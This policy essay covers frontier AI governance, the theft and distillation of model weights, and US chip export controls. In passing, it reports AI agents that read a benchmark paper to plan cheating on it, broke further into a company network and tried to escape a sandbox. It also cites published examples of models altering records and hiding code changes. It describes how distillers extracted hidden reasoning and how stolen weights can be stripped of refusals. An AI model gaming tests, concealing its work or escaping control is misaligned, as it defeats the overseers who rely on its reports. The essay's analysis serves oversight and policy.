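Outside evaluators barely slow AI companies down because they have no power to stop the companies' work, and this is a large part of their appeal to the companies. METR can publish a damning report about a training run, but Anthropic still decides whether the run continues. The arrangement is still well worth having, since a company has good reason to improve its safeguards if it knows an outsider will describe them publicly.

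### The White House Accord and the missing federal law

The US government has mostly relied on voluntary promises. In August 2026 it met the leading AI companies about a framework for reviewing frontier models and kept the rules private, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

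The one-page Accord calls for four layers of protection. A company should control and monitor its models during training and use, partly to make sure they don't hack into systems by accident. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check them too. An independent committee of the board should oversee the process and make sure problems get fixed.

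These are sensible steps, and the first two address what went wrong at OpenAI fairly directly. But the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that it doesn't name an auditor or set a common testing method, so each company can choose how strict its own examination will be. The text does allow the steps to become law later, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

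Congress has not yet done so. In September, IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* considered an AI safety law unlikely before the November elections, although members of both parties wanted to act. A Senate subcommittee planned to investigate OpenAI's part in the July attack, and its chairman, Josh Hawley, sent Altman 16 questions.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) has since proposed a federal law that would require developers to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI may improve itself and the pace of frontier development. The first three requirements would reduce both accidents and misuse while slowing development only a little, though the limits would slow it more.

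Some states have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both build on the safety policies that AI companies wrote for themselves, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Such laws have an important advantage over promises, because a company that spends money on safety knows its American competitors must do the same. These laws don't bind Chinese developers, but much of the pressure on American companies comes from one another.

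### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's experience shows how competition weakens a voluntary commitment. In 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need as its models reached various levels of ability. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic would pause, which the policy said could mean having to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

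On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). In a statement cited by Firstpost, the company also blamed greater competition and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

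This argument has some merit. A company that stops for a year may lose its influence over how others build AI, along with the revenue that pays for its safety research. But a pause by one company can still help if its competitors slow down a little in response, as they did in Gan's three-company model. Anthropic's conclusion follows only if its competitors are much less careful and keep going at full speed.

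The obvious criticism is that Anthropic dropped the promise, which PC Gamer called the company's "defining safety promise" in a headline, just when it might have started to matter. A commitment to pause is easy to keep while safeguards are keeping up and competitors are far behind. Its purpose is to bind the company when pausing is hard, and Anthropic must have known in 2023 that it would have competitors.

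Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for regular risk reports, some outside review of them and a plan for improving safety. These are useful, and METR's criticism of the February risk report shows that outside review can be more than a formality. But the company can rewrite the policy whenever it likes, and it issued three more versions by the end of May.

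Written promises also did not reliably predict which company would slow down. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training after a frightening accident and strong test results from a new model. Anthropic, usually the more openly cautious of the two, said its safeguards were good enough to continue. Both decisions may have been right, but a government can't count on either company making the same choice next time.

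### What China already requires

China also regulates its own AI systems. According to Sheehan, it has introduced the most extensive and detailed AI regulations in the world over the past four years. Developers must register their models and have them tested, and experts from industry, universities and government write the technical standards.

China's early AI rules dealt mainly with information, because Beijing wanted to be sure that AI wouldn't weaken its control over what people read online. Regulators have since added a system for labelling AI-generated content and strict rules for companion chatbots, and they are starting to develop safeguards for AI agents. The agent rules are the least developed, but they are the most relevant to an accident like the one at Hugging Face, since a Chinese model could pass every test for forbidden political content and still break out of a sandbox.

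Sheehan finds that China's AI rules didn't dramatically slow Chinese innovation, which is evidence against the claim that any binding law would make the United States lose its lead. Stricter safety rules could still slow development more, since registering a chatbot takes much less time than holding back a training run until its safeguards are ready.

### Making the rival's AI safer too

A country can also lower the risk of accidents involving its rival's AI by giving away safety methods. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies publish what they learn about safety and others copy it. He thinks competition for staff speeds this up. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

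That pressure is probably weaker in China, where fewer researchers are choosing between Anthropic and a local company. But Chinese developers have their own reasons to want agents that don't attack their networks, and they can copy methods from published research without admitting they needed them.

An agent that follows instructions more reliably is safer, but it is also a better product and more useful to a military. Sheehan suggests as a rule of thumb that if a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it.

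Those figures are illustrative, since nobody can measure safety that precisely, but they show why sharing can be worthwhile. In the invented example from the previous section, making the rival's AI 25 per cent safer would cut its accident risk from 10 to 7.5 per cent, and the total risk from 25.4 to 23.3 per cent. If "2 per cent more capable" means that the rival progresses 2 per cent faster, it would gain about a week of progress each year.

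Some information is much safer to share than other information. OpenAI's finding that agents misbehave more when they have impossible tasks and huge amounts of computing time is useful to any developer but gives a competitor almost no advantage. The same is true of descriptions of misbehaviour. Anthropic has published examples of models altering records, hiding changes to code and mislabelling transcripts so that other developers can test for the same failures.

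Tests for dangerous abilities need more care. Sheehan would like the two countries to compare ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately escape human control. But developing a test for an ability can come close to developing the ability itself. Where the details are too risky to share, he suggests discussing only the general approach. It seems unwise to share a detailed test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, but fairly harmless to share a method for checking whether an agent obeys an order to stop.

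Publishing a test can also help AI agents cheat on it. In the July incident, the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and used it to plan their cheating. Developers may do better to exchange some tests privately. Competitors can cooperate on testing. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI reported running their own safety tests on each other's public models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. American researchers don't need permission to test Chinese models with published weights and publish the flaws they find.

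If American and Chinese companies all relied on one kind of monitor, they would share its blind spots. Sharing several methods would help, as would Chinese work on new ones. Frontier safety research is a younger field in China, but Sheehan thinks future breakthroughs may well come from there.

American officials can learn things from direct talks that they can't learn from published papers. They have no reason to believe a Chinese official who says that his government takes a risk "very seriously", but after a few hours of detailed questions about how that government tests for the risk, they should have a good idea of whether anyone there has thought about it. Sheehan wants such talks to make each side confident that the other understands the dangers, which he thinks is possible even when neither government trusts the other's intentions. The Americans still can't learn from these talks whether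 a Chinese company will run the test before it switches on its next model.

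## Protecting models from theft and copying

A company can make its model very safe, but it can't control how a rival uses the model if the rival steals the weights. Distillation, which means training another model on the original's outputs, gives a rival less than stealing the weights does. But it doesn't require a break-in, so preventing it requires different defences.

### What a thief gains

A lead is useful for safety mainly because it gives the leader time. A company nine months ahead can spend three of them on testing and still be in front. If China copies the weights during those three months, the company has given up that time and lost most of its lead anyway. Parrack therefore calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as a rival could take much of it overnight.

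Someone who steals a model does not get the people who know how to build the next one, and still needs enough chips to run it. These limits will matter less as AI does more of the work of AI research. IFP expects foreign governments to prioritize stealing any American model that can do AI research by itself, since they could use it to train their own models.

Slowing down also gives thieves more time to steal a model. Suppose, for illustration, that a spy agency has a 10 per cent chance of stealing a model each month. The chance that it has not stolen the model after six months is about 53 per cent (0.9 to the sixth power). If better security cuts the monthly chance of theft to 2 per cent, that figure rises to 89 per cent. A company that plans a long delay should therefore improve its security before the delay starts.

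A stolen model can also be more dangerous than the original. Many safeguards are separate from the weights, such as the software a developer runs to screen requests, look for suspicious use and ban accounts. A thief can run the model without them. Developers also train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train it further and remove most of the refusals. If the thief then leaks the weights, criminals and terrorists can use the model too.

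### RAND's five security levels

The best-known scale for the security of model weights comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that a company at each level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack | Main kinds of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
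| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Basic precautions, such as good passwords and prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Good commercial security, such as two-step logins, encryption and network monitoring |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and dishonest employees | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, staff checks and regular test attacks |
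| SL4 | Routine operations by leading spy agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, weights that stay encrypted during use and tight limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Physically isolated networks, purpose-built hardware and strict control of suppliers |

A company can reach the lower levels mostly by carefully using products it can already buy. The upper levels require it to change how its staff work and how it builds its data centres. For example, a chip normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder on that machine could read them. Some newer chips decrypt them only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't access.

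Limits on outgoing data work because the weights of a large model take up a lot of space. If they fill one terabyte and the connection to the outside world carries only one megabyte per second, copying them out takes more than 11 days, which gives the company a good chance of noticing. These limits don't stop an employee from walking out with a disk, so staff checks and physical security are also necessary.

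### How secure the companies are in 2026

According to IFP, American AI companies can't currently prevent well-resourced state hackers from stealing their model weights. This puts the industry below SL4 on RAND's security scale. Parrack agrees that the companies are not on track to keep out a state, but that judgement relies on RAND's 2024 report, and some companies may have improved since. Both judgements are about the industry as a whole. Companies rarely publish details of their security because doing so would help attackers, so outsiders can't easily tell which company is safest.

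The July incident is a concern because for several days OpenAI didn't realise that its own agents were breaking further into its network. A foreign spy would have to get in from outside, but would probably take more care to stay hidden.

Security that can keep out state attackers will take years to build. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. When the lead is about nine months, a company that waits until it has a model worth stealing will start far too late. Parrack counts extra time to improve security among the benefits of pacing.

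The financial cost looks more manageable, at least at first. IFP cites RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a small proof-of-concept data centre built to SL4 or SL5, and $277–345 million for a larger version. Both would run finished models. Protecting the much bigger sites where companies train new ones would presumably cost a lot more.

IFP wants the government to build the first such facility, with chips supplied by industry. If a company then trained an unusually dangerous model, it could move the weights there while it improved its own security. The facility would also be a safer place to test models that might try to escape, as OpenAI's did. IFP recommends that the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, write security guidelines for the whole industry. It also wants American intelligence agencies to do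 more to counter threats to AI companies.

The government has to be involved because a company can't fully protect its models by itself. It doesn't know which foreign agencies are targeting it or what tools they have. It also has far less experience than the NSA in thinking like a spy agency.

### Copying without a break-in

Companies often distil their own models, using a strong "teacher" to train a smaller, cheaper "student". The dispute is about secretly distilling a competitor's model on a huge scale.

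The reasoning that a teacher model writes out before it answers is especially valuable for training a student model. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that distillation is most useful at the stage of training where a model learns to reason by imitating written examples. A student that sees only final answers has to work out the steps in between.

Just Security reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through over 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of those exchanges. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, when the company released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched its efforts to that model within 24 hours.

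The campaigns Anthropic described in September were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes the following exchanges to five Chinese companies:

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | Between May and July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | Between May and July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
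| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. DeepSeek's total is much smaller, but it covers only two weeks and averages about 860,000 a day, roughly half of Alibaba's average if Alibaba's campaign ran for all three months. In June, Anthropic had told US officials of 28.8 million Alibaba exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to a letter cited in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). The two Alibaba counts overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

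Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so these companies mostly reached it through proxy services, which open accounts elsewhere under false identities or with stolen payment details. SenseTime bought transcripts from resellers who had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned its answers as their own and kept at least some of them for training.

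One of the Moonshot users, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. The footage went to an American company without the user's knowledge. Beijing therefore has its own reason to stop this practice, whatever it thinks of distillation.

### How strong is the evidence?

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it wants the US government to act against them. The Chinese embassy called a similar White House accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

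On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added their own accusations to Anthropic's. In a joint warning, they named six Chinese companies and said these had targeted models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. The agencies described distillation as the "core" of the companies' strategy for developing AI, according to CyberScoop. The agencies may have got some of their information from the American companies, so their claims may not be fully independent of Anthropic's. Still, it is fairly clear that copying happened on a large scale.

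It is less clear how much the copying helped. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that the number of exchanges is a crude measure, because training on another model's answers is difficult and sometimes makes the student worse. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges probably didn't help it nine times as much as 16 million would have. (How many months all this is worth to China matters most for deciding how far the United States can slow down.)

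Distillation also creates a safety problem, because Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the student. General reasoning ability helps with almost any task, including harmful ones, so a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, as Anthropic found in its own experiments.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is a worrying example. Anthropic says Zhipu used leading American models to improve the model's cyber abilities. CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks published so far, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Better defences at American companies can't undo its release.

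### Defences against distillation

American companies mainly try to protect their models' reasoning. Anthropic now shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning and encrypts the full version. On several recent models, only the account that produced a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can send it back to the model to continue the work. This makes it harder for a banned copier to continue with the same material under a new account. Anthropic also stops new business accounts from changing the earlier part of a conversation, which had been a common way to trick Claude into revealing its reasoning.

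Anthropic has trained separate AI systems to detect and block attempts to extract reasoning. The systems wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

Account checks are harder to get right because a single fake account can look normal. Anthropic looks for signs that many accounts belong to the same organisation, such as similar requests and payment details, and tries to ban the whole group. Users who seem to be reselling access or working from an unsupported country may have to prove their identity. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, a French news report. Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, which makes repeated attempts expensive.

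Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that these measures have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI has reported a similar improvement, with its testers now recovering hidden reasoning in less than 1 per cent of attempts, down from 54 per cent.

A cut of 90 to 99 per cent is impressive, but in a campaign the size of Alibaba's it would still let through between 1.5 million and 15 million exchanges' worth of data. The higher figure is close to the total that alarmed Anthropic in February. Anthropic also measured only the reasoning taken through its own service, so it can't tell whether the copiers gave up or went to another American company.

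Some companies that are blocked from copying one model switch to another. Zhipu first tried to copy the cyber abilities of Fable, Anthropic's best publicly available model at the time. When Fable's safeguards got in the way, it switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker. A company may therefore achieve little by protecting only its newest model, and the industry may achieve little if one company has poor defences.

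### Why coding is hard to protect

Hiding the reasoning works well for a maths problem whose answer is a single number, because a student model learns very little from the answer alone. It works much less well for agentic coding, as ChinaTalk explains. A model that writes software has to open files, edit them and run tests, and many of these steps happen on the customer's computer. The customer can see every step and the finished code.

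A copier can test the code that an American model writes and train its own model on the examples that work. It can also use the same tests to train its model by trial and error. American companies can't hide the code from users without making the product useless.

This gap is unfortunate because coding is so important to both cyberattacks and AI research, and because copiers have concentrated on it. MiniMax's campaign targeted agentic coding and the use of software tools, and software engineering was one of Alibaba's main targets.

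Even hidden reasoning isn't completely safe. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models improved greatly when trained on these reconstructions. Anthropic expects that "attackers will find ways around these safeguards".

The most reliable defence is to limit who can use a model. By September, Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which was available to the general public. Withholding every good model to stop copying would be very expensive, but withholding a few of the most dangerous ones makes sense.

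### What the US government could add

The White House accused Chinese organisations of industrial-scale distillation in a memo on 23 April. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said distillation lets foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In the memo, the White House also promised to share intelligence with American companies, develop good practice and explore ways to punish the copiers.

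*AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), by the Washington think tank IAPS, criticised the memo for not specifying which punishments the government would use. It also recommended that decisions on chip exports take distillation into account, since a company needs chips to train on what it has copied.

The proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would have the Commerce Department identify those who copy American AI models and the proxy services that help them. Officials would then vote on whether to restrict their access to American technology, and the president could also impose financial sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 in April. If it doesn't become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

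Sanctions might deter a company like Alibaba, which does a lot of business abroad. They would probably have less effect on a small proxy service that can close and reopen under another name. The threat of sanctions is also weaker against a company that already expects to lose access to American chips.

Helping American companies work together may be more useful. When Anthropic bans a network of accounts, OpenAI and Google would benefit from knowing which accounts it banned, but competitors who share information about customers risk breaking antitrust law. IFP wants regulators to say clearly that companies may share information about threats. It also supports the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bill that would protect companies that do this. Under the current draft, a company could probably use that protection only after a long and expensive stage of a lawsuit,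 so IFP wants courts to dismiss such cases promptly.

### Judging security by the five questions

Protecting models reduces misuse by third parties, because fewer people get a powerful model without its safeguards. It also somewhat reduces accidents with the rival's AI, by delaying when the rival gets very capable systems. It does little about accidents at home, although a secure data centre can help contain an escaping agent.

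Protecting models from theft and copying works even if China changes nothing, and China can't easily undo its benefits. Chinese companies and spies will look for new ways to steal and copy models, so the defences need constant work. But each new method takes them time to develop, and a rival that has to do its own research is slower than one that can copy.

Better security also makes other measures more effective. A company can slow down more safely if its lead is harder to steal. Chip controls are meant to make powerful models expensive for China to build, and they work better when Chinese companies can't avoid much of that expense by copying. The controls also make distillation less effective. IFP notes that a model learns less from distilling a much larger one, and Chinese companies with fewer chips have to train smaller models.

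Better security would probably also help a later agreement. A limit on training achieves little if one country can sign it and then steal the other's best model. Public accusations could make talks more awkward, but companies can improve most of their defences without accusing anybody.

The main limitation of protecting models from theft and copying is that it does nothing about models China develops independently. Chinese companies have good researchers and a growing supply of chips. Perfect security would slow them, but they would still eventually reach today's American level, with whatever safeguards they chose.

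### What it costs

Strict security slows research because scientists get less done when they have to use an isolated network and ask permission to install software. If it made a company's research 10 per cent slower, to use an invented figure, the company would lose about five weeks of progress a year. Accepting that delay is reasonable if it protects a nine-month lead. The company could reduce the delay by applying the strictest rules only to its most capable models.

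Defences against distillation also cost money. Anthropic says it has given up significant revenue by refusing business from the networks behind the copying. The defences also harm some innocent customers. A false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent could produce up to 1,000 mistakes in a million legitimate requests, and a customer may have to pay for a request that Anthropic wrongly blocked.

The loss of openness is more troubling. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it made the model less effective at some work on developing frontier AI, partly to avoid helping competitors. The model's documentation disclosed the policy, but users couldn't tell when it applied to them. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026). After complaints, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic makes Claude Fable guardrails visible*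 (2026) explains that a researcher testing the model with hidden safeguards could mistake a deliberate restriction for a real lack of ability.

Visible safeguards can also interfere with testing. When Fable 5 blocked a request, it often passed the work to an older model, so outsiders were partly testing that model instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, concluded that this made it impossible to measure Fable 5's abilities directly. Hidden reasoning has a similar drawback, because independent researchers can't check it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't.

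Companies can make up for some of this by giving trusted evaluators special access, as Anthropic has done with METR. That still leaves out most academics and foreign researchers, who sometimes find problems that the insiders miss.

### Signs that security is failing

A company that hasn't detected a theft may just have poor detection, because good thieves try not to leave traces. Realistic test attacks are better evidence of whether its models are secure. If a team with the skills of a spy agency can reach the weights without anyone noticing, a real agency probably can too. Learning about a break-in from somebody else, as OpenAI did in July, is also a bad sign.

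The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of defences against distillation, because it rises both when copying increases and when detection improves. Better measures are how long a campaign runs before the company stops it and how much data gets out. The price of resold access to Claude in China could be another clue, since it should rise if the defences are working.

The Chinese models also provide evidence of copying. Some describe themselves as Claude, which suggests that their training data included Claude's answers, though a few of those could have come from public websites. A sudden improvement without a matching increase in compute would be more suspicious. If a Chinese company unexpectedly matched an American model that was never available to the public, ordinary distillation would be an unlikely explanation, and investigators should check whether someone had stolen the model's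 weights.

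## Restricting chips and chipmaking equipment

Better security can stop China from copying American models, but Chinese companies can still build their own. They need compute to do that, and since 2022 the United States has tried to limit how much they get.

Chips are easier to control than most things that go into AI. The American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, points out that China has plenty of data, factories and skilled people but is short of advanced chips. American companies such as Nvidia design the best ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with American, Japanese and Dutch machines. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes keeping these chips and machines from China as a central aim of American policy until Trump's second term.

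### Three points of control

A government can restrict finished chips, the machines that make them, or the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

A shortage of finished chips affects an AI developer's training, research and deployment. Training a frontier model can take 100,000 chips or more working together. A company with more chips can also run more experiments and find better methods sooner. Once a model is ready, the number of chips limits how many customers, soldiers or AI agents can use it at the same time.

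Restricting chipmaking equipment works more slowly than restricting chips. China keeps the chips it has, but it can't make as many new ones or make them as well. The most advanced machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and China has no access to them. Its factories use older machines and expose each chip several times to get finer patterns. These older machines need maintenance by their foreign makers, so restricting servicing can slow factories that already have them. China also struggles to make enough high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that AI chips need.

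Restricting rented compute can work fastest, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer. Until November 2026, American rules covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. A Chinese company could therefore train a model in Malaysia on chips that it couldn't legally import. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their best models this way in South-East Asia.

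### The rules in December 2026

The rules on finished chips have changed several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned sales to China of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay just within the existing limits. It allowed them again a few months later. In December it said it would also permit the H200, a much more powerful chip. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain banned.

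Since January 2026, the Commerce Department has reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Shipments can't exceed half the number sold to customers in the United States. Buyers must screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The US government also collects a 25 per cent tariff when the chips pass through the country.

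That cap is generous. Khawam puts it at nearly 900,000 H200s or similar chips, about twice what Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026. Two researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also doubted that anyone could enforce the conditions, because once the chips are in China, a buyer can pass them on.

The Commerce Department's rule on rented compute was issued on 16 November and took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know the centre gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that share work count as one.

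The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre's owner needs a US licence to start renting these chips to a Chinese company above the limit. Owners who were already doing this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Unless the buyer is American, suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of smuggling.

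A limit of 750 chips is far too low for training a frontier model. But a Chinese company could still rent smaller numbers of chips from several unconnected data centres to run experiments or serve customers.

The rule may also be open to legal challenge. The Commerce Department used to say that its export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. It had supported a bill to extend its authority, apparently because it thought it needed one, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

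Congress may soon strengthen all three kinds of control. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. None of the three had become law by 5 December.

| Bill | Aimed at | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Finished chips and rented compute | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese use of advanced chips abroad |
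| Chip Security Act | Smuggling | Require a way to track exported chips or check that the buyer still has them |
| Match Act | Chipmaking machines | Have US officials negotiate tighter controls with allies, then apply American controls to foreign companies. Those companies would need permission to service restricted machines in China |

Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking chips was untested and might be impossible. But in the week that Congress's leaders reached their deal, Nvidia announced it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its software for locating chips.

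### How much compute China has

China makes far fewer AI chips than the United States and its allies. In testimony to Congress in June 2026, David Feith cited an IFP estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips that year, while American companies would make about 6.9 million. Huawei's output would be roughly 1 to 2 per cent of the American total. Nvidia's best chips are also five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's.

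The same gap appears in data centres. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest, but has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026). China has abundant energy, but Huawei can't make enough chips, and its best ones use more power for the same work.

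Huawei's chips are still useful. In December, DeepSeek said the chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Answering customers' requests is easier to divide among many chips than training is, so this is weak evidence that Huawei can replace Nvidia for training frontier models. But using Huawei chips to answer requests frees Nvidia chips for other work.

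Smuggling has greatly weakened the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. In one case, American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers.

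Renting remote access to AI chips may now matter more to China than smuggling them. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an IFP estimate that renting could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. IFP's forecast for the end of 2027 puts smuggled chips at only 7 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate of a third at the end of 2025. Even if smuggling had stopped completely after Epoch's estimate, China's total compute would have to grow nearly fivefold in two years for the share to fall that far. The two groups probably count different things. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes its own estimate as reliable only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because nobody knows how much compute China rents and smuggles.

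Part of China's chip shortage is now Beijing's own choice. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. By then around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. On Khawam's figures, those chips represent more computing power than Chinese factories were likely to produce all year. The Straits Times reported that Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" on China's efforts to build its own chips.

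### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese compute

The controls have clearly reduced China's compute. Their effect on Chinese models is harder to see, because those models are only about seven to nine months behind American ones.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that one reason is that China can keep up without matching the United States' total number of chips, as long as it gathers enough in one place for a single company. China could do that for now, but CSIS expects it to get much harder as frontier models come to need millions of chips each. If so, the controls will have more effect in a few years than they have had so far.

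Distillation and gaps in the controls also help Chinese developers keep up. Anthropic cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has made a similar claim about DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. The current American lead is therefore weak evidence of what well-enforced controls would do.

Chinese developers say a shortage of chips is holding them back. In January Alibaba's top AI scientist gave at most a 20 per cent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, mainly because of a lack of compute. Developers have some reason to exaggerate the shortage, since they want more chips, but they also have a reason to understate it, since their government would rather hear that the controls are failing.

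A rough calculation suggests how far closing the remaining gaps could extend the American lead. Suppose that renting and smuggling supply 40 per cent of China's compute, about what IFP forecast for the end of 2027, and that its total compute grows 2.5-fold a year. Losing that 40 per cent would set China's compute back by a little under seven months. If its models fell behind by the same amount, the American lead would grow to between 14 and 16 months.

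That is probably too high, because enforcement is never perfect, China would replace some of the lost chips, and a model's quality depends on more than compute. But a company that trains its best models on rented chips would lose much more than the national average.

### Do controls make AI safer?

A longer lead doesn't by itself make anyone safer. In May 2026, Anthropic argued for controls by describing two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its controls and stopped most distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it has done neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic thinks the first scenario would be safer, partly because in a close race companies feel pressure to skip tests and governments hesitate to regulate them.

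The safety argument for restricting chips and chipmaking equipment assumes that controls widen the lead, that a wider lead allows the leader to be cautious, and that the leader will choose to be.

The first is probably true, although the size of the effect is uncertain.

The second claim is partly true. A government that is a year and a half ahead can regulate its companies with less fear of losing. But Anthropic's closest competitors are OpenAI and Google, and a longer lead over China doesn't slow the race among them. The lead could also make China less cautious, and the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han offers weak evidence for this. A company with few chips may also be reluctant to use them to monitor its models.

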